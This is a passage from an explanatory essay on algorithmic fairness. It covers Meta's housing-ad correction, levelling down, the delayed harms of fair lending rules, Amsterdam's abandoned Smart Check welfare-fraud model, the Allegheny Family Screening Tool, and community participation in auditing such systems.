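Imana and colleagues tested the correction by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as hair care, golf, university courses and insurance. They switched the correction on for one copy in each pair by labelling it as housing. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget and was shown to an audience drawn evenly by race and sex from North Carolina's voter records.

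The correction reduced the variance for race, which was above 10% in all 18 tests without it. With it, all 18 fell below 10%, and 15 fell below 5%. The variance for gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible ratios from the corrected advertisements, so the correction may be somewhat less precise than it looks. But the effect also appeared in the raw figures, where about 60% to 65% of the audience for the hair product was Black without the correction and about 43% or 44% with it.

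The average corrected advertisement also reached 9.8% fewer people and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. In four of the six comparisons Imana and colleagues made for the hair product, the corrected version reached fewer people in both groups. The tests were small and did not advertise housing, so the percentages may not hold for a large landlord's campaign. But they show that the official measure can improve while fewer people see an opportunity.

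Meta could have avoided this trade-off. When Imana and colleagues split an advertisement's budget, the ad reached more people in every group than it did with Meta's correction, and at a lower cost.

By mid-2025 Meta had voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit advertisements, but it seemed to have much less effect there. When Imana and colleagues labelled the advertisement for the hair product as one for jobs or credit, 55% to 60% of its audience was still Black, and the variance stayed above the limit set for housing advertisements. Meta had set no public targets for job or credit advertisements.

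Neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues measured whether more people from any group enquired about a home or moved into one. The evidence shows a better fairness score and a change in who sees advertisements, but not whether anyone is better housed.

### Levelling down

Reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off, without helping the other, is called levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods encourage it. Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer but misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose 100 people in each group will develop the disease:

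| | Cases found, white patients | Cases found, Black patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Flag more borderline Black patients | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Also flag fewer borderline white patients | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Instead, flag many more Black patients | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Flagging fewer white patients closes the gap, but it misses ten more cancers and finds no additional ones among Black patients. Flagging many more Black patients also closes the gap and finds the most cancers, but it also sends more healthy people for scans.

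Developers can level down unintentionally. They usually look for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing borderline predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to change them in both groups. Closing it only by finding more cancers among Black patients would mean flagging people with very low predicted risk, and most of those extra flags would be wrong. Reports on fairness also tend to give only the gap, which is zero whether 70 or 80 cases are found in each group.

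Mittelstadt and colleagues followed the instructions for two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on public datasets about income and credit. Both toolkits narrowed the gap between groups by improving results for the disadvantaged group and worsening them for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who reviewed image-analysis software and found that most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group.

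The toolkit tests are good evidence of what the methods do by default, but not of how often organisations harm people by using them. A loss for one group can also be necessary for another to gain, as when a lender has only a fixed number of loans to give. The objection to making a group worse off is strongest in cases like cancer screening, where finding tumours in white patients needn't prevent doctors from finding them in Black patients.

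Mittelstadt and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up on fairness. They propose "levelling up", which replaces the demand for equality with a minimum standard for every group:

maximise accuracy, subject to share of cases found(g) ≥ m for every group g.

With m set at 80%, the developer would have to find more cancers among Black patients and would have no reason to miss any among white patients. Someone still has to decide how many unnecessary scans are acceptable, and a hospital short of scanners might not be able to meet the standard.

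Other evidence suggests that levelling down is avoidable. The companies named in Gender Shades narrowed the accuracy gaps in their systems while improving overall accuracy, and Imana and colleagues' split budget reached more people in every group than Meta's method. But both approaches took more work than adjusting a finished model until the gap disappeared, which is a reason to expect levelling down wherever nobody checks for it.

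### When extra loans do harm

A fix can also hurt a disadvantaged group even when it gives the group more of a benefit, such as loans. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) show how this could happen in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, but defaulting lowers it and may make it harder to borrow again. If a lender has to approve more people from a group, it may lend to some who are likely to default, and the group's average score may fall.

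In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting takes away 150. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

Borrowers gain from a loan on average only if ρ, their chance of repaying, is above two-thirds. Lenders usually require a higher chance, because a default costs them much more than a repaid loan earns. If it costs four times as much, the lender breaks even at ρ = 0.8. A lender that cares only about profit would then turn down people whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, even though they would gain from a loan on average.

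Suppose group B has 100 people. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance, 30 have a 40% chance, and the other 30 are even less likely to repay.

| Group B applicants approved | Loans | Expected defaults | Average change in the group's credit score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of repaying | 20 | 2 | +10.5 | +10 |
| 75% or better | 40 | 7 | +14.3 | +5 |
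| 40% or better | 70 | 25 | −3.8 | −55 |

The lender earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default. The average includes people who don't get loans, whose scores stay the same.

Left alone, the lender would approve only the first 20 people in group B. Suppose it also serves group A, which has 1,000 people, 700 of them with a 90% chance of repaying. It lends to 70% of group A and 20% of group B until a regulator orders it to lend to both at the same rate. Cutting group A's rate to 20% would cost the lender 250 units of profit, while raising group B's to 70% would cost only 65, so it raises group B's. Group B gets 50 more loans, but its average credit score falls. This outcome is more likely when the disadvantaged group is smaller, because its defaults cost the lender less.

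Liu and colleagues tested the model on about 300,000 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender was more cautious with everyone, and equal rates did not lower that average. The researchers also tested a rule requiring the lender to approve the same share of borrowers who would repay in each group. This rule did not lower the average score in either case, but they prove that under other conditions it can give a disadvantaged group fewer loans than a lender seeking only profit would.

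The model shows how harm could occur, but doesn't measure whether it does. Liu and colleagues chose the 75- and 150-point changes in credit score, and they assumed that being refused a loan does a person no harm. But someone who can't borrow to repair a car may lose a job. A credit score is also a poor measure of how well someone lives. Liu and colleagues point out that extra loans are more likely to help if the lender underestimates how reliably a group repays, as it might if its data reflect past discrimination.

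They suggest a more direct approach, where the lender tries to improve the disadvantaged group's outcomes as much as possible without giving up more than a set amount of profit. In the example, the lender would make 40 loans to group B. This raises the group's average score more than either of the other policies and costs the lender only five units of profit.

Later researchers have tried to build this idea into training. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, present a method that keeps the chance of choosing a model with unfair long-term effects below a level the user sets, and they report that it worked in experiments. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes other methods that adjust the model using estimates of the later effects of decisions. A lender could use these methods only if it knew what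 happened to its borrowers afterwards, which Liu and colleagues had to assume.

### Trials that would settle the question

Hospitals could switch in random order from a health-risk score based on cost to one based on illness. Researchers would compare emergency admissions, blood pressure and diabetes control, and deaths separately for Black and white patients. They should also randomly offer the programme to some patients near the cutoff. Otherwise a disappointing result could mean either that the new score chose the wrong people or that the programme helps nobody.

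A randomised trial of the kidney credit would be hard to justify, since it would deny some people waiting time they are owed. But Boston Medical Center notes that transplant centres have applied the policy unevenly, so researchers could compare similar patients at centres that found and credited most of their eligible candidates and at centres that did not. The study should follow patients for five or ten years, measure mainly survival and years spent on dialysis, and include patients whose old blood tests are missing.

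Meta could randomly assign housing advertisements to its ordinary system, its current fairness correction or a split budget. Guidehouse or another reviewer would count how many different people the advertisements reached in each group, as well as how often each advertisement appeared. Landlords and estate agents would need to report how many of those people enquired and how many found a home.

A lender could approve a random share of the applicants just below its cutoff and follow everyone in that range for several years, including those it refused. This would replace Liu and colleagues' assumed gains and losses with measured ones, and show whether refusal is as harmless as they assume. The lender would need to cap loan sizes and interest rates, because some of those approved would default.

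A developer can first check for levelling down without a trial, by publishing each group's results before and after the fix, along with the gap between groups. If every group's results improved or stayed the same in testing, a trial could then establish whether people benefit. If one group's results got worse, the developer should have to show, before anyone uses the model, what the other group gained.

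## Who decides whether a system should be used at all?

Before a trial can show whether a fairness fix helps people, someone has to decide whether to use the system on them at all. Amsterdam's city government made that decision when it built software to screen welfare applications. It tested the software for bias, repaired it and consulted a body representing welfare recipients, which told the city to stop.

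### Amsterdam's plan for fairer fraud checks

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can refer it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a system for choosing cases, so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. One document projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

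Officials knew of earlier failures. Rotterdam had ranked its welfare recipients with a model that used 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and referred the top 10% for investigation. According to internal documents found by Lighthouse Reports, the model was only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. The city put the model on hold in 2021 and later said it had found bias that it couldn't remove.

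Smart Check used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so staff can see what raised a score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee then confirmed that the case deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the final decision.

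The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The labels also depended on the judgement of those staff.

### The Participation Council says no

Amsterdam's Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and people from advocacy groups. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, records three objections:

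- The model treated characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk, which the council considered discriminatory.
- The city would process every applicant's personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council put fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

The city responded by changing the model and continuing the project. It removed age and other variables and took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. It also argued in the register that a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. Its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the Participation Council was never going to support the project. He said its members were too emotional about the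 benefits system and feared another scandal.

These changes dealt with the complaint about age. The promise of fewer investigations partly addressed the complaint about proportionality, provided the model worked. But the council mainly objected to scoring every applicant for suspicion, which no change to the variables could fix. The elected city council had no vote at this stage. Its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to launch it.

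### The first bias and the repair

In May 2022 the city tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
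| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of the four measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the remaining one, the third. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

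That measure can hide unequal false positive rates, because it equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate, which in these figures is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to 13.7% to match the Dutch one, the model would have passed the city's test, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been flagged about 34% of the time, compared with 26% for Dutch ones.

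By the city's measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing software, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often.

Reweighting the training data removed most of the gap by nationality. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women. Lighthouse later found that the reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had never tested for.

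### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the repaired model in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Lighthouse, the model increased the number of investigations and was barely more likely than caseworkers to pick cases that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. The original model had been biased against men and foreigners.

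The extra investigations probably came from a threshold that was set too low and would have been easy to raise. The model had learned from records in which most cases deserved investigation, so it overestimated how common such cases were among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias test was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether the pilot included a proper comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced their screening, while the joint investigation describes a human reviewing the same applications. A reviewer who already knows the model's result can't provide an independent comparison,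 so neither claim about relative performance is secure.

The bias result may well have been inconclusive. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the same 22% difference would just pass the usual test of significance.

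Lighthouse Reports also depended on the city for its figures. Privacy law prevented officials from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse sent them tests to run and received totals in return, according to its account in *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, although the main pattern held.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council accepted the decision the following April. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

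The city council had already abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The official decision doesn't mention Smart Check. The city promised a new arrangement and said it would consult organisations representing welfare recipients in the meantime.

### What should a system be compared with?

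When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than staff. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

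Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said that recipients had always complained about it. But she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, burdensome paperwork and official distrust. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its algorithms, asked why it didn't build software to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

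Comparing software with caseworkers is reasonable if the city will screen applicants for fraud anyway. The comparison leaves out other uses of the same money, and it can make software look good only because the existing process is bad. But anyone who wants to reject the software should also say what will happen to the people caseworkers wrongly flag.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, offers much better evidence on how software compares with staff working without it. Since August 2016 its child welfare office has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The tool combines county records about a family into a score from 1 to 20. The highest scores lead to a default recommendation to investigate, which a supervisor can override.

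Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined what the tool would recommend by itself. NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* reports that the tool recommended investigating nearly a third of cases involving Black children and less than 21% of those involving white children. Social workers reduced the gap by using their own judgement.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, instead compared decisions staff made with the tool to those made before it was introduced. Beforehand, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. They checked the removals result against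 reports that state law requires the county to investigate regardless of the tool's score. They object that the Carnegie Mellon comparison is theoretical, since the county never let the tool decide alone.

The two findings are compatible. Staff using the tool can treat Black and white families more equally than staff did without it, and more equally than the tool would by itself.

Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, belonged to the team that built the tool, so they have a stake in the result. Evaluations that the county commissioned from other researchers had similar results. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reported smaller racial differences after the county introduced the tool "and surrounding policy and practice changes", so the tool may not account for the whole reduction.

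According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the gap narrowed partly because more white children had cases opened for services. Those children gained if a case brings help, but if it mostly brings surveillance and the threat of removal, the county narrowed the gap partly by making them worse off.

Rittenhouse and colleagues report that wrong decisions in both directions became less common for both Black and white children. But they judge a decision by whether the child was later removed from home, which depends on the same child welfare system. Using arrests to measure crime has the same problem, and so does the tool, which predicts whether a judge will order a removal within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Allegheny County DHS's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the tool estimates something different,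 the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm".

A randomised trial elsewhere, described by Rittenhouse and colleagues, avoided this problem. Grimon and Mills gave child protection workers access to a risk score for some cases, chosen at random. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries and narrowed racial gaps in contact with the agency. Only 4% of the children involved with that agency were Black, so the effect on racial gaps may differ in Pittsburgh.

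Staff who can overrule the software can catch its mistakes, but they can also limit its benefits. When a technical fault produced some incorrect scores in Allegheny, staff were less likely to follow those scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to very high or low scores and ignored those in the middle. They rarely changed a decision to match a score, often because they thought the software gave too much weight to a family's past and had too little information about its present situation.

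Some objections to Allegheny's tool don't concern accuracy. AP reported that families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores, so they can never be sure what part the tool played in a case. Virginia Eubanks criticised the tool in *Automating Inequality*, and Allegheny County DHS replied in 2018 that her account contained numerous inaccuracies. The county also cites an outside ethics review that approved the tool, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. That is a good reply to someone who expects the tool to make worse decisions than staff, but it doesn't address the objection of a parent who wants to see the score and dispute it.

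The county still uses the tool and has advised other places that are considering one.

### When accuracy was not the objection

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM said that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon then suspended police use of its product for a year. By August 2018 Microsoft had nearly closed the accuracy gap that Gender Shades had measured, but in 2020 it too said that it was not selling face recognition to US police departments and would not do so until a national law governed the technology. The companies' reasons had more to do with how police might use the software than with how often it made mistakes.

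Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021. IBM's promise was narrower than it sounded. The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported in 2023 that the company had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that included face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its pledge because the system was not for mass surveillance. American police could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as Clearview AI. The withdrawals therefore mainly changed which companies supplied the police and had less effect on what the police could do. Each company could also interpret or reverse its own promise.

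Legal limits last longer, though they vary in what they restrict. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face recognition match. Under a 2024 settlement meant to guard against such errors, they may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The European Union's AI Act restricts what police may use the technology for, however accurate it is. Since February 2025, the Act has banned them from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few tasks such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, police generally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded images, which the Act regulates less strictly.

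City governments can also loosen their bans or fail to enforce their own rules. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and loosened the ban in 2022. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, despite rules that limited them to searching for particular suspects in violent crimes.

### What participants find

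When officials and affected groups disagree about a system, advocates often propose participation. One argument for it is that residents notice things experts miss. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council objected to a system's use of age before the city removed that factor.

Michael Katell and colleagues worked with community groups in Seattle, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington, to write a toolkit for questioning officials about algorithms and surveillance. In *Toward Situated Interventions for Algorithmic Equity* (2020), they report that the groups found material about local systems and rules more useful than a general guide. The researchers also came to think that talk of "bias" could mislead, because it suggests that better data is the solution and distracts from whether anyone should use the technology.

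Seattle residents had an unusual chance to put their questions to people with the power to refuse, because a 2017 ordinance requires city departments to seek the council's approval for surveillance technology. Katell and colleagues don't show that the toolkit led the council to refuse anything. King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2021 after a campaign by civil liberties groups, but it is unclear whether the toolkit contributed.

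For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four workshops with 22 public school educators on O'ahu about AI tools that generate text for lessons. The educators noticed omissions in the text. For example, ChatGPT's account of Captain James Cook described tensions and Cook's "tragic" end but left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief of Hawai'i Island and the diseases his crew brought. Each sentence could pass a test of factual accuracy despite these omissions.

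The teachers wanted tools that would identify sources, flag problems and show whether an answer reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts. Ordinary citation tools link a claim to a document, but the teachers also wanted to trace the genealogy of the knowledge, which is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. The workshops produced designs for such tools, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that any AI company changed a product.

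In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer participants at an AI conference examined four hypothetical systems, including a therapy chatbot for queer youth and software that removes sexually explicit images. They traced harms to choices that developers make before training a model. For example, past therapy records may contain the view that being queer is an illness, and a chatbot trained on them may repeat it. Participants asked whose norms had defined "sexually explicit", because a drag performance might count as explicit when a similar heterosexual one did not. They also recognised that a flawed chatbot might be better than nothing for someone who can't safely see a therapist.

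This is useful evidence about which questions to ask, but it doesn't show that community audits find more than expert ones. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that they made no comparison with an expert audit. The participants already worked in AI-related fields, had 30 minutes for their analysis, and followed worksheets that may have steered them towards similar answers. The systems were also hypothetical, so the audit couldn't lead directly to a repair.

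Amsterdam's Participation Council achieved more than either workshop, since the city removed variables on its advice. But the city built and tested the system against the council's wishes, and stopped 20 months later, saying it could not rule out discrimination. openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing Smart Check, which is a fair description of how the model changed but not of who decided whether to use it.

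### Evidence and authority

A better pilot could settle whether software like Smart Check outperforms caseworkers. Both would screen the same applications independently, and investigators would check the flagged cases without knowing who had flagged them. They would also check a random sample of unflagged applications to find what both had missed. The city would set the number of applications in advance so that the pilot could detect a gap of a given size. In Allegheny, researchers with no stake in the tool could track children's injuries and health, which don't depend on the agency's own decisions. To test what residents' participation adds, researchers could have residents and experts audit the same working system separately, then count how many of each group's findings led to a repair.

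A pilot could not settle whether a city may score every applicant to find the 3% who commit fraud, or whether parents have a right to see a score that could lead officials to visit their home. These disputes are about who has authority over the system. If affected people can only advise, officials keep that authority. A veto would let affected people block a system, but that could preserve a human process that treats some of them worse, and a small council may not speak for everyone it represents.

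An elected council has a stronger claim to decide for the whole city, but most voters don't receive welfare. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) describes a survey of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide benefit claims. Participants chose between a slower decision by a human and a faster one by AI, which would wrongly reject more claims. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Offering a right of appeal to a human increased trust only slightly.

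Councillors can learn from the survey that they are likely to misjudge recipients' views, but not how much weight to give those views. One workable arrangement is for an elected council to hear from the people a system would score, publish a reply to their objections, and then vote on whether the city should build it. Under this arrangement, Amsterdam's councillors would have debated the Participation Council's advice in 2022, before the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 applicants.
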